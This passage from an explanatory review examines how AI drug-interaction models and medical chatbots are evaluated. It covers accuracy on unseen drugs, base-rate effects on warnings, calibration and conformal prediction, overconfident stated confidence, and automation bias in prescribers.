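A developer who picks a model by its score on unseen pairs may pick the wrong one for new drugs. Gil-Sorribes and colleagues compared four ways of describing a molecule to a model. On unseen pairs, a fingerprint (a fixed checklist of chemical fragments) scored highest at 0.899, and features from a graph network scored lowest at 0.856. On chemically dissimilar drugs the order reversed, with the graph features at 0.324 and the fingerprint at 0.287. Both scores fell by more than 0.5 between the two tests, far more than the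 gap between them in either test.

Jin and colleagues found a much bigger reversal when they withheld 30% of the drugs from training and tested six models on them. MKG-FENN had the best score on familiar drugs in both datasets, at 89.6 and 82.1 out of 100. On withheld drugs, it fell to 41.9 in the first dataset, the worst of the six, and to 37.8 in the second. CASTER, which had been third and fourth on familiar drugs, came first on withheld drugs in both datasets, with 68.5 and 55.8.

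MKG-FENN learns partly from a graph of known interactions, and a new drug has no links in that graph. CASTER works from chemical fragments, which every molecule has. That may be why their ranking reversed. MKG-FENN also classed nearly every pair of unseen drugs as an interaction in the test by Liang and colleagues described earlier.

A model's age is also a poor guide to its accuracy. DeepDDI, from 2018, was the least accurate of the ten models on unseen drug pairs, but it came fifth when both drugs were unseen, ahead of several newer models.

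### Whether larger models do better

Making the model larger does not reliably help with new drugs. Xu, Wu and colleagues attached three encoders, which are models pretrained on large collections of chemical structures, to the same interaction module. When both drugs were unseen and the encoders were left unchanged during training, larger encoders did not consistently score higher. Retraining the whole encoder on interaction data improved the scores on unseen pairs, but gave no reliable gain when both drugs were unseen. The team's explanation is that retraining distorts how the encoder represents unseen drugs.

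Three encoders are a small sample, and they differ in more than size, but Park and Lee found something similar when they used language models to turn drug descriptions into numbers. Meditron-7B, which has seven billion parameters, reached 57.0% accuracy with two unseen drugs. BioBERT, a far smaller model from 2020, reached 56.9% and a slightly better macro-F1.

One likely reason is that the training data contain many pairs but few drugs. The 1.39 million pairs in the Gil-Sorribes dataset come from 4,437 drugs, so a larger model has more capacity to memorise those drugs without having more drugs to learn from. Neither study tested the largest general language models, which were trained on far more pharmacology than any interaction dataset contains.

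### From a balanced test to a hospital's prescriptions

Yes-or-no tests usually contain equal numbers of interacting and non-interacting drug pairs, but most pairs that doctors prescribe need no change. The table shows results for a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 10,000 drug pairs, where only the share of clinically important pairs varies.

| Share of pairs that matter | True warnings | False warnings | Positive predictive value |
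|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test) | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

In the 1% row, 100 pairs matter and the tool finds 90 of them. The other 9,900 pairs do not matter, but the tool flags 5% of those, which is 495. Only 90 of its 585 warnings are correct. The general formula, where b is the share of pairs that matter, is

positive predictive value = sensitivity × b / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

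The true share in a particular hospital is hard to know because it depends on the patients and on which interactions are considered important. When the share is small, specificity affects the proportion of correct warnings much more than sensitivity does. At a share of 1%, only 17% of warnings would be correct even if the tool found every interaction. Raising specificity to 97.5% instead would halve the false alarms and make 27% of warnings correct. For half of the warnings to be correct, specificity would have to be about 99.1%.

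Whether 15% is good enough depends on the decision. Under the rule given earlier for acting on a prediction, changing the prescription after every such warning makes sense only if a missed interaction is at least 5.5 times as bad as a needless change. A pharmacist who has time to review 585 pairs but not 10,000 would find the tool valuable. About one in 940 of the unflagged pairs matters, compared with one in 100 of all pairs before the check.

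AUROC does not reflect this problem, because it does not change with the share of pairs that interact. If the scores of interacting and non-interacting pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has an AUROC of 0.98. Under the same assumption, a yes-or-no model with an AUROC of 0.76, roughly the level in the tests with two unseen drugs, would have to flag about 6,050 of the 9,900 other pairs to catch 90 of the 100 that matter. About 1.5% of its warnings would be correct, compared with 1% if pairs were chosen at random.

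A benchmark also counts each drug pair once, while a hospital may see a common pair hundreds of times a month. If the tool is wrong about that pair, it repeats the mistake each time, so it can be much less accurate on the ward than on the benchmark. It can also be more accurate, if it is right about the few dozen combinations that make up most of the prescribing.

### Chatbots and medical AI tools

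Researchers grade a chatbot's answers against a database or what a pharmacist wrote. The largest test on interactions was of ClinicalKey AI, Elsevier's retrieval-based tool, which draws on the publisher's books and journals. *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) compares its answers on 280 drug pairs with those of Lexidrug, the database formerly called Lexicomp. The researchers chose pairs with common and clinically significant interactions. Lexidrug rated only one pair as needing no action, so the test cannot measure how often ClinicalKey AI would warn about a harmless pair.

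The team reports that the tool agreed with Lexidrug in more than 99% of cases on whether an interaction works through blood levels or combined effects. Based on the published totals, agreement could be at most 97%, unless the team counted pairs rated "both" as matching either answer.

Its advice was much stricter than Lexidrug's. It recommended avoiding the combination for 174 pairs, compared with 110 in Lexidrug, and modifying treatment for 32 pairs, compared with 108. Part of this gap may come from how the team matched the answers, because Lexidrug's "modify" category can include switching to another drug. Both sources advised against combining simvastatin with strong CYP3A4 inhibitors.

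The largest disagreements involved some cancer drugs, such as erlotinib and dasatinib, taken with medicines that suppress stomach acid. Acid suppression can cut absorption of these cancer drugs by 40–60%, and ClinicalKey AI often advised stopping the acid-suppressing medicine altogether. That advice is pharmacologically sound, but it could leave a patient with untreated symptoms when changing the timing or the medicine might have been enough.

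ClinicalKey AI also rated the evidence as high for 85% of the pairs, compared with 23.5% in Lexidrug. The researchers suspect that it rates a detailed article in a good journal as strong evidence, even if the article describes only a few cases. An inflated evidence rating could mislead a prescriber more than an inflated severity grade, since a doctor who doubts a warning would look at the evidence rating next. The tool named alternative drugs for 278 pairs, compared with 150 in Lexidrug, but nobody checked whether the alternatives were suitable.

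The study has no ratings of harm. It also doesn't give a software version or test date, though the team submitted it in May 2026. It uses a single database as its reference standard, and other databases often grade the same pairs differently. Some of the tool's stricter ratings may reflect newer research.

### Accurate citations and misread research

OpenEvidence is a free search engine for doctors. According to Fortune (2026), it draws its answers from medical journals and labels the strength of the evidence. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports on a study by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues in which the tool recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medicine and answered a question about managing a miscarriage with research that did not apply. According to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a group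 of Wisconsin health librarians, the researchers asked specific drug-therapy questions and checked both the answers and the summaries of sources. That is a good way to find out whether serious errors occur, but a handful of chosen questions cannot give an error rate. The notice appeared in June 2026, so the tests do not cover models released later that year.

Misread research is harder to spot than an invented reference. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in answer to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated, but they did not check whether the sources supported the claims. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven studies from 2024 to 2026, found errors of interpretation in answers whose citations were accurate. To catch the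 miscarriage error, a pharmacist would have to read the cited paper and check whether its patients resemble the one in question, because confirming that the paper exists would not reveal the mistake.

OpenEvidence has nonetheless done better than general chatbots on drug questions in small tests. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) summarises two of these tests but doesn't give the software versions. In one, Ipema and colleagues gave five chatbots 30 questions that drug-information pharmacists had already answered. Three pharmacists graded the replies on a 25-point scale. OpenEvidence averaged 17.8 and ChatGPT 15.7, and all five chatbots scored below the drug-information pharmacists.

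In the other test, Surbaugh and Moeller asked four tools how to dose long-acting antipsychotic injections. OpenEvidence was 95% accurate with one wrong answer, which implies 20 questions. With so few questions, its true accuracy could be as low as 75%. ChatGPT was 40% accurate. Most of the errors were about what to do after a missed dose, where the right answer depends on how late the patient is and how long they have been on the drug.

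### Incomplete answers

General chatbots leave things out more often than they give dangerous advice, at least in the older tests. *A real‐world analysis of AI chatbot performance for medicines information enquiries* (Yorkston, Borrie and Chin, 2026) tested Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini in January 2024 and again in May 2024, using 20 questions that a New Zealand medicines information service had answered in November 2023. Each question began with "I'm a pharmacist". An earlier abstract under the same title lists the subjects as pregnancy and breastfeeding, pharmaceutical questions, dosage, and a combined group for interactions and adverse reactions, so only some of the 20 questions were about interactions.

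The researchers compared each reply with the service's own answer and agreed on a rating. In January, only four of Copilot's replies and two of Gemini's were complete, free of any risk of harm and sufficient to start managing the patient. Thirteen of Copilot's replies and fifteen of Gemini's were incomplete. None carried a high risk of harm, but with only 20 questions, the true rate could still be as high as about one in seven. The scores in May were not significantly different, although a test this small would detect only a large change.

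Paola (2026), in *AI chatbots ‘insufficient’ source for meds info*, reported the study to Australian pharmacists in August 2026, more than two years after the second round of testing. The study's results describe Copilot and Gemini as they were in early 2024, so they don't measure how either product performs now.

Two other studies found similar gaps. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, the median answer from Copilot contained 61.1% of the relevant information and the median answer from Gemini 73.8%, though what they included was mostly accurate. For *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini and Copilot 76 questions in Thai in March 2025. All three did poorly on medicines for children, herbal and dietary supplements, and available dosage forms. Each category had only four questions,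 so these results only suggest topics to check.

An omission can be as harmful as a wrong statement. For example, an answer on warfarin and a new antibiotic might correctly explain the interaction but leave out the extra blood test that makes the combination manageable.

The type of question also affects the result. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* cites a study in which ChatGPT, running GPT-4, answered 79% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 66% for clinical pharmacists. In the paper's own test, 97% of the queries concerned a particular patient, and physicians outperformed ChatGPT. Questions about drug interactions usually concern a particular patient too, because the answer depends on the dose, kidney function and what else the patient takes.

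### What is known about newer models

Chatbots change so quickly that a study of them can be out of date by the time it is published. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a scoping review, describes a test on drug safety in people with kidney disease in which ChatGPT-3.5 agreed with Micromedex 64.5% of the time and ChatGPT-4 agreed 81.4% of the time, a drop of almost half in disagreements.

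The few tests of more recent models conflict. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that researchers at the hospital system NYU Langone compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The three general models scored higher on 100 questions from physicians, some about medicines, in grading that covered correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

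Doximity, a professional network for doctors that sells its own AI assistant, reports the opposite result from a benchmark called NOHARM. More than 50 researchers built the benchmark, which uses 1,100 scenarios in ten specialties to measure how often a recommendation could harm a patient. Doximity says specialised medical systems consistently beat general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and that its own assistant came first. The company has a commercial interest in that finding, although it describes the study as independent work from Stanford and Harvard. The two studies compared different products on different questions, so both results could be correct.

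In October 2026 Doximity released another comparison, this time between its own dose-checking tool and general AI models. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reports that Doximity's tool outperformed the general models, which the company said made many errors. A vendor testing its own product can easily choose questions that suit it, so an outside team needs to replicate the results.

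None of these newer tests measures performance on drug interactions separately, so it is unclear whether the current version of ClinicalKey AI still exaggerates its warnings or whether those of Copilot and Gemini still give incomplete answers. Researchers could usefully test each new release on the same set of interacting and harmless drug pairs and publish the version and date with the results. Chatbots are harder to test on unseen drugs than interaction models, because a chatbot's training text probably includes the leaflet of every established medicine. The nearest equivalent is to ask about interactions published after the chatbot's training ended, with its search function switched off.

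### What accuracy leaves out

All of these tests, from the DrugBank benchmarks to the pharmacists' gradings, compare one answer with another. The harm ratings are judgments about what might happen if someone followed the advice. No clinician acted on the answers and no patient was affected, so none of the studies measured whether patients are better off when their doctors or pharmacists use the tool, which only trials in care can do.

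The difference can be large even for a perfect tool. Suppose the software correctly flags all 1,000 patients in a group who use an NSAID alongside an anticoagulant. If the NSAIDs caused all the extra bleeding in the Danish study described earlier, stopping them would prevent about 28 bleeds a year. If prescribers dismissed nine out of ten warnings, the software would prevent about three, although its sensitivity would still be 100%.

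## Estimating how uncertain a prediction is

An accuracy figure describes a tool's performance over thousands of drug pairs, but a pharmacist has to decide about one pair at a time. An uncertainty estimate applies to a single prediction and should indicate how much to rely on it. Several methods produce such estimates, but they work best on drugs that resemble the training data, for which predictions are least needed.

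### Conflicting data and unfamiliar drugs

Some predictions are uncertain because the data conflict. For instance, the three databases grade apixaban with diclofenac differently, so a model trained on them has no single grade to learn. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. More data of the same kind won't reduce it, though better labels would. Other predictions are uncertain because the training data contain nothing like the drug. This is epistemic uncertainty, and a laboratory test on the new drug would reduce it.

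A model's ordinary score reflects uncertainty from conflicting labels but largely leaves out uncertainty about drugs unlike those in the training set. Conflicting labels pull the score for similar pairs towards the middle, as with the 40 look-alike pairs described earlier. But the training penalty is calculated only on pairs in the training set, so nothing moves the score towards the middle for a drug that resembles none of the drugs in those pairs.

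The toy model described earlier computed z = −3 + 5.2 × s, where s was 1 if one drug blocked an enzyme that clears the other. Suppose s instead measures how strongly the drug blocks the enzyme, and every training drug has a value between 0 and 1. For a new compound with s = 2, z is 7.4 and the score is 0.999. No training example supports that score, because the formula for z continues in a straight line beyond the data. The compound might block almost none of the enzyme in a patient because the body barely absorbs it.

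A model can also return a confident score when it has no information about a drug. In the DrugBank dataset that Gil-Sorribes and colleagues built, about 234,000 of the 1.39 million pairs include a drug without a usable chemical structure. The team replaced the missing structures with zeros, and a model computes a probability from zeros just as it does from a real structure.

*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction* (2026) measured this kind of overconfidence in models of PROTACs, drugs that mark a protein for destruction. In the most confident group of predictions, the models gave an average probability of 94% that a compound was active, but 65% were active. In the least confident group, the average probability was 5%, but 29% were active. Discarding the less confident half of the predictions raised AUROC, which measures how well the models rank active compounds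 above inactive ones, from 0.65 to 0.68. Keeping only the most confident 5% lowered it to 0.62, which was worse than using all the predictions.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Among pairs to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% should interact. Researchers use two main measures. The first is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

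Here N is the number of pairs, p is the model's predicted probability that a pair interacts, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if not. A perfect model scores 0, and one that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

For the second measure, researchers sort the predictions into groups by probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare each group's average probability with the share of its pairs that interact:

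expected calibration error = Σ (n/N) × |observed share − average probability|

where n is the number of pairs in the group.

Suppose a model gives five drug pairs a 0.9 probability of interacting, and three of them interact. It gives another five pairs 0.2, and one interacts. The predicted probability is 0.3 higher than the observed rate in the first group and equal to it in the second, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The squared errors for the ten pairs add up to 2.45, so the Brier score is 0.245. If the developer changes the 0.9 to 0.6, the calibration error falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.20.

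A model that gives all ten pairs a probability of 0.4, the overall share that interact, also has a calibration error of 0, although it can't tell any pair from any other. Its Brier score is 0.24, worse than the corrected model's and slightly better than the original's. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate pairs that interact from pairs that don't, so developers should report it alongside the calibration error.

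Researchers don't agree on how small the calibration error should be. *HADRec* (2026), a system that recommends medicines from hospital records, had an error of 0.09 on one set of records and 0.04 on another, and its developers treat anything below 0.10 as acceptable. The PROTAC study uses a limit of 0.05, which the first result exceeds. Small samples also make the figure less reliable. *Project Hermes* (2026), a method for checking health predictions from wearable devices, reports a calibration error of 0.09 from 47 cases and a largest gap in any group of 0.06. The calibration error is an average of the gaps and cannot exceed the largest one, so the two figures cannot both describe the same groups.

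A low average calibration error can also hide large errors on the cases that matter most. Suppose 1% of pairs are dangerous, and a model gives each of them a 5% probability of danger and every harmless pair 0%. The calibration error is 0.01 × 0.95, or just under 0.01, which passes either limit even though the model rates every dangerous pair as 95% likely to be harmless.

### Calibration on new drugs

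Gil-Sorribes and colleagues measured calibration in the same four tests in which their models' accuracy fell as the drugs became less familiar. Confidence is the probability a model gives to the category it chooses from six. A model's average confidence is at most its accuracy plus its calibration error, and equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every group of predictions.

| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
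|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen pair | 90.5% | 0.019 | 92% |
| One unseen drug | 67.2% | 0.171 | 84% |
| Two unseen drugs | 49.6% | 0.318 | 81% |
| Chemically dissimilar drugs | 34.3% | 0.322 | 67% |

The models were probably overconfident throughout. If so, their accuracy fell by 41 points between the first test and the third, while their confidence fell by only 11. A developer who published only the first row could truthfully call the models well calibrated.

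Developers can correct a model's calibration after training. They fit a curve from raw scores to observed frequencies, using pairs with known answers that the model has not seen, so that a score of 0.9 becomes 0.6 if 60% of the pairs with that score interact. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery*, a study of models that predict whether a drug binds to a protein, found that this correction can improve accuracy and calibration when combined with a good method for estimating uncertainty.

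The correction works only for cases like those used to fit it. The PROTAC researchers fitted theirs on a held-out part of the training data, and the calibration error was still 0.15 on the test cases. *CaliPPer* (2026) fits the correction as a function of distance from known data, so the same raw score can yield a lower confidence when a case is unfamiliar. In tests on immune receptors and targets absent from training, it improved AUROC in 40 of 45 comparisons. A single increasing curve applied to every score could not have improved AUROC, because it leaves the order of the predictions unchanged.

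### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a set of copies of one model, perhaps five, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The developer runs a drug pair through all five and uses the average score as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty. If the copies return 0.92, 0.90, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.93, the average is 0.91 and the standard deviation is 0.01. If they return 0.95, 0.20, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.85, the average is 0.63 and the standard deviation is 0.27. The copies fit the training data about equally well, so a wide spread suggests that the data don't determine the answer for this pair. Five scores close to 0.50 suggest instead that the training labels for similar pairs conflict.

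Dropout takes less computation than training several copies of a model, because it needs only one. During training, many programs switch off a random fraction of the model's internal numbers at each step, so that the model doesn't come to depend on a few of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. To estimate uncertainty, they leave it on, run the same pair perhaps 50 times, and use the average and spread of the results. The 50 runs are variations on a single set of weights and tend to agree more than separately trained copies do.

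Neither method detects a mistake that all the copies share. Every copy of the toy model would miss the bleeding risk from taking ibuprofen with rivaroxaban and give the pair a similar low score, so the spread of their scores would be close to zero.

*The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) tested an ensemble of models that predict how compounds change gene activity in cells. The test compounds had ring frameworks that were absent from the training data. Over 42 million predictions, the average error rose steadily from 0.15 where the ensemble's copies agreed most to 0.43 where they agreed least, in units where 1 means a doubling of activity. The correlation between the spread of the copies' predictions and the error was only 0.33, but single errors vary by chance even when the spread is right, so the steady rise is more informative.

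Multiplying the raw spread by a single constant corrected its size. After that, 68.0% of true values lay within one standard deviation and 93.8% within two, against an ideal of 68% and 95%. The researchers took the constant from other compounds with unfamiliar frameworks, which probably explains why it worked here when the PROTAC correction did not.

Few studies test uncertainty estimates on drugs that were absent from the model's training data. *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines* compared several uncertainty methods only on new cell lines, because the models still extrapolate poorly to unseen drugs.

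Some interaction models learn to output an uncertainty directly. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Scale Graph Neural Process*, added this term to the training penalty:

(p − y)² / v + ln(v)

v is the uncertainty the model reports for the pair. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a pair that doesn't interact, the squared error is 0.81. Reporting v = 0.81 then gives a loss of 0.79, while v = 0.1 gives a loss of 5.8, so training favors an uncertainty that matches the squared error. But the model learns this from errors on the training drugs, and its AUROC was 0.99 on familiar drugs and 0.75 on unseen ones. The paper defines a correlation between reported uncertainty and actual error but gives no value for it, so it is unclear whether v rises for new drugs.

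*Towards interpretable drug interaction prediction via dual-stage attention and Bayesian calibration* describes an interaction model with a statistical correction step. Removing the step raised the mean squared error from 0.094 to 0.21. With yes-or-no labels, this error is the Brier score, and 0.21 is not much better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. The step clearly helps the model, but the Brier score alone doesn't show whether the gain comes from better calibration or better ranking.

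### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee instead of a score. It works with any model and returns every answer that it cannot rule out at a chosen error rate. With an error allowance of 10%, the steps are:

1. Set aside 99 drug pairs with known answers that played no part in training. These are the calibration pairs.
2. For each, compute an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer.
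3. Sort the 99 error scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new pair, keep every answer whose error score would be at or below the cut-off.

The rank in step 3 comes from a formula that Rakhshaninejad, Jürgens and colleagues (2025) give in *Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Estimation in Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*. It is the error allowance subtracted from 1, multiplied by the number of calibration pairs plus one, and rounded up:

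0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90

Suppose the cut-off for the error score is 0.70. A new pair with an interaction probability of 0.95 has an error score of 0.05 for "interaction" and 0.95 for "no interaction", so the tool returns only "interaction". A pair with a probability of 0.60 has error scores of 0.40 and 0.60. Both are below the cut-off, so the tool keeps both answers and abstains.

If the new pair comes from the same source as the calibration pairs, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the 100 scores are sorted. The score is no larger than the cut-off in 90 of those places, so the set includes the correct answer at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a bad model produces a high cut-off and the tool returns both answers for most pairs.

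The same method can put a range around a predicted exposure ratio. The error score is the distance between the predicted and measured ratios, usually on a logarithmic scale. If the cut-off corresponds to a factor of 2, a predicted ratio of 3 becomes a range from 1.5 to 6, which spans weak to strong interactions under FDA's categories. A company that saw only the 3 would plan for a moderate interaction. According to *From time-series deep learning to physics-constrained population pharmacokinetics*, a review of AI models that predict drug exposure, most predictions in the field are single numbers and such intervals are rare.

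### How the guarantee can mislead

A 90% guarantee over all pairs does not apply to each kind of pair separately. Suppose a tool checks 10,000 pairs, of which 100 are dangerous. The guarantee allows 1,000 errors, so the tool could be wrong about all 100 dangerous pairs and 900 others and still meet it. This could easily happen because 99 randomly chosen calibration pairs would include only about one dangerous pair, whose error score could be the largest without moving the cut-off.

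The remedy is to calibrate a separate cut-off for dangerous pairs on dangerous pairs alone. This takes at least nine of them, because with eight the cut-off would be the ninth-smallest of eight scores, which does not exist. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the method must then return every possible answer. A developer would need to label about 9,900 randomly sampled pairs to collect 99 dangerous ones.

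Rakhshaninejad and colleagues tested group cut-offs on 118,036 measurements of how tightly 2,068 compounds bind to 229 proteins. When the compounds were new, using a separate cut-off for each protein kept the error rates of individual compounds and proteins closest to the target. Each protein had about 515 measurements, enough for a stable cut-off, while each compound had about 57. When both the compound and the protein were new, pooling compounds and proteins with similar error patterns worked better. With new compounds, every method was overconfident at both the 90% and 95% levels. The team thinks this is partly because they used one fixed test set. Measurements of the same compound also tend to be wrong together, so a few badly predicted compounds can shift the overall result.

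The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions its clinical relevance on these grounds. With 99 pairs, a little under half of all calibration sets produce a tool whose true coverage is below 90%, and about 6% produce one below 85%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes setting the cut-off higher, so that developers can be confident in the coverage of the particular tool they built.

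A bigger problem arises when new cases differ from the calibration set, since the counting argument assumes that they come from the same source. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) built five models of kidney disease whose prediction sets were meant to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. Four of the five met that target on patients from the original dataset, but on a different group of hospital patients, the sets contained the correct answer only 21–25% of the time. The second group was a small demonstration dataset and the models didn't concern drugs, but a newly invented medicine breaks the same assumption if the calibration pairs contain only established ones.

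### Abstention in an interaction model

*Trustworthy Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction Model via Weighted Aggregating Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents what its developers call the first conformal method designed for drug interactions. They had difficulty reaching the promised coverage when they applied the standard method directly. According to the abstract, their weighted version reaches that coverage on familiar drugs and outperforms other methods when one or both drugs are new.

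In *MARD*, Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with seven billion parameters to sort drug interactions from DrugBank into seven families, such as changes in metabolism or absorption, and to give reasons. When the model answered once per drug pair, its calibration error was 0.228. Where its confidence was between 80% and 90%, its accuracy was 29 percentage points lower, so it was right a little more than half the time.

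The team then had the model answer each pair eight times and combined the votes with a second model's rating of the reasoning. For each family, they set a cut-off below which the tool abstains. On familiar drugs, the calibration error fell to 0.151 with the votes and ratings alone and to 0.068 with abstention. Macro-F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.68, but the tool answered only 38.7% of pairs, so a pharmacist would have to check the other 61.3% some other way.

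The tool's cut-offs were meant to make 85% of its answers correct. It answered 74% of pairs and got 64% of those right. On the two tests with less familiar drugs or pairs, it got 61% and 63% right. The team reports that calibration was almost unchanged on those tests, which is encouraging, but the tool missed its accuracy target on familiar drugs too. One likely reason is that the researchers set seven cut-offs from only 1,000 pairs.

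Standard conformal prediction doesn't guarantee accuracy among the cases where a tool gives a single answer. Suppose a tool with a 90% guarantee returns "either" for 60 of 100 pairs and a single answer for the other 40. "Either" always contains the correct answer, so all ten permitted errors could fall among the 40. The tool would still meet its guarantee, but only 75% of its single answers would be right.

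A tool can also abstain when it lacks information about the drugs. For the pair mephedrone and mosapramine, MARD's search found no enzyme, transporter, target or pathway information for either drug, so the software adds a warning to the prompt that the model should consider abstaining. This rule catches a case that a confidence score might miss.

### Confidence stated by language models

When asked how sure it is of an answer, a chatbot will usually give a percentage. Few studies have compared these percentages with the chatbots' accuracy on medication questions. MARD's single answers provide direct evidence of overconfidence, but MARD is one small specialised model. ClinicalKey AI's inflated evidence ratings, described earlier, also suggest overconfidence.

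*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of general questions, also found that models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. Reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them impossible to answer. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models had worse Brier scores than a program that guesses at random and reports its true odds of being right. None of the questions tested pharmacology, so the ranking of the models may not carry over to medicines, but a hospital still can't assume that the most accurate chatbot also gives the most reliable confidence estimates.

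Small language models are the worst at judging their own confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models with three to nine billion parameters gave nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), part of the cause is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which pushes stated confidence towards certainty. That study also found a signal inside the models that tracks their accuracy. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this signal reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven, but it requires access to the model's internal values, which a hospital using a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

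Anyone can test a prediction by repeating the question and seeing whether the answer changes. Riyazat and colleagues found that a model trained only to imitate other models' answers changed its prediction for 51.4% of drug pairs when they swapped the order of the drugs. An answer that changes deserves little trust, but a stable answer can still be wrong. On new pairs, their finished model named the same family in both orders 95% of the time but the correct family only about half the time.

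### What developers should report

Park and Lee, who built one of the interaction models described earlier, write that clear communication of uncertainty is necessary before anyone deploys such a tool. *Graph-Based Machine Learning for Predicting Drug–Drug Interactions*, a systematic review, asks for calibrated risk estimates before clinical use. An uncertainty report that a hospital, company or regulator could act on would contain at least the following:

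- Calibration for each severity class, with the number of pairs in each. The Brier score and calibration error for severe interactions should stand apart from the overall average. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of tools for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, also recommends checking the probability ranges in which clinicians make decisions.
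- Accuracy and calibration by novelty of the drug, from unseen pairs to chemically dissimilar drugs. Novelty should cover the proteins a drug acts on as well as its structure. In a comparison of drug–protein binding models, Chung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Splits*, found errors 37% larger for unfamiliar proteins than for unfamiliar ring frameworks.
- The abstention rate, together with accuracy on the pairs that the tool did answer. Developers should break both down by severity and novelty, since a tool that abstains on most severe pairs leaves the hardest work to the pharmacist. They should also state what happens to a pair after the tool abstains, because a blank screen looks the same as a safe result.
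- The strength of evidence behind each warning. A clinical study, an inference from known pharmacology and a model's score alone are very different grounds for changing a prescription. When the developers of *Prediction of multiple types of drug interactions based on multi-scale fusion* looked up their model's 20 highest-scoring new pairs in DrugBank, they found 14. The other six, including aspirin with the cancer drug bortezomib, could be errors or undiscovered interactions, and a warning about them should make that clear.
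- The date of the training data, the calibration data and any database the tool searches. Drugs approved after the training date are unseen drugs, whatever the tool's average accuracy. Databases also change their existing records. All 23 of the citations that MARD's checks could not match, out of 73,509, pointed to DrugBank entries that the database had retired in April 2026.

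## Overreliance and ignored warnings

A warning protects a patient only if the prescriber or pharmacist responds to it sensibly. Clinicians may accept a tool's output without checking it or dismiss a correct warning. Drug interaction software encourages both mistakes because it gives many unimportant warnings and misses some important interactions.

The term automation bias comes from research on aviation. Mosier and Skitka defined it in 1996 as using a computer's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", that is, taking a tool's advice instead of checking for oneself. It leads to omission errors, as when a pharmacist dispenses ibuprofen with rivaroxaban because no warning appeared, and commission errors, as when a doctor withholds a safe antibiotic because of a false alarm.

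To measure automation bias, researchers have to compare how people perform with a faulty tool and with no tool. A pharmacist who misses a drug interaction while using software might have missed it without the software, so the error alone does not prove automation bias.

### The e-prescribing experiment

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, made that comparison with 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees. Each student read short histories of nine fictional patients and entered a list of three or eight medicines for each into a simulated prescribing system. One medicine on every list was dangerous enough that the patient should not have had it under any circumstances, and the others were safe. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

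In three scenarios the system warned about the dangerous medicine. In three others it gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and a false warning about a safe one. In the last three the checking was switched off, and the students knew this. To clear a warning, a student either removed the medicine or typed a reason for keeping it. The Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard guide for doctors, was built into the system in every scenario and contained what students needed to spot each error.

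| Warnings | Dangerous medicine missed | Safe medicine withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

About a fifth of the missed errors were drug interactions. Over similar numbers of scenarios, students missed 28 interactions when they had no warnings, 7 when the warnings were correct and 60 when the warnings were wrong.

The errors occurred even though the researchers had told the students that the warnings were highly accurate but occasionally wrong. The researchers had also told them to always check the warnings against the handbook and to trust the handbook if the two disagreed.

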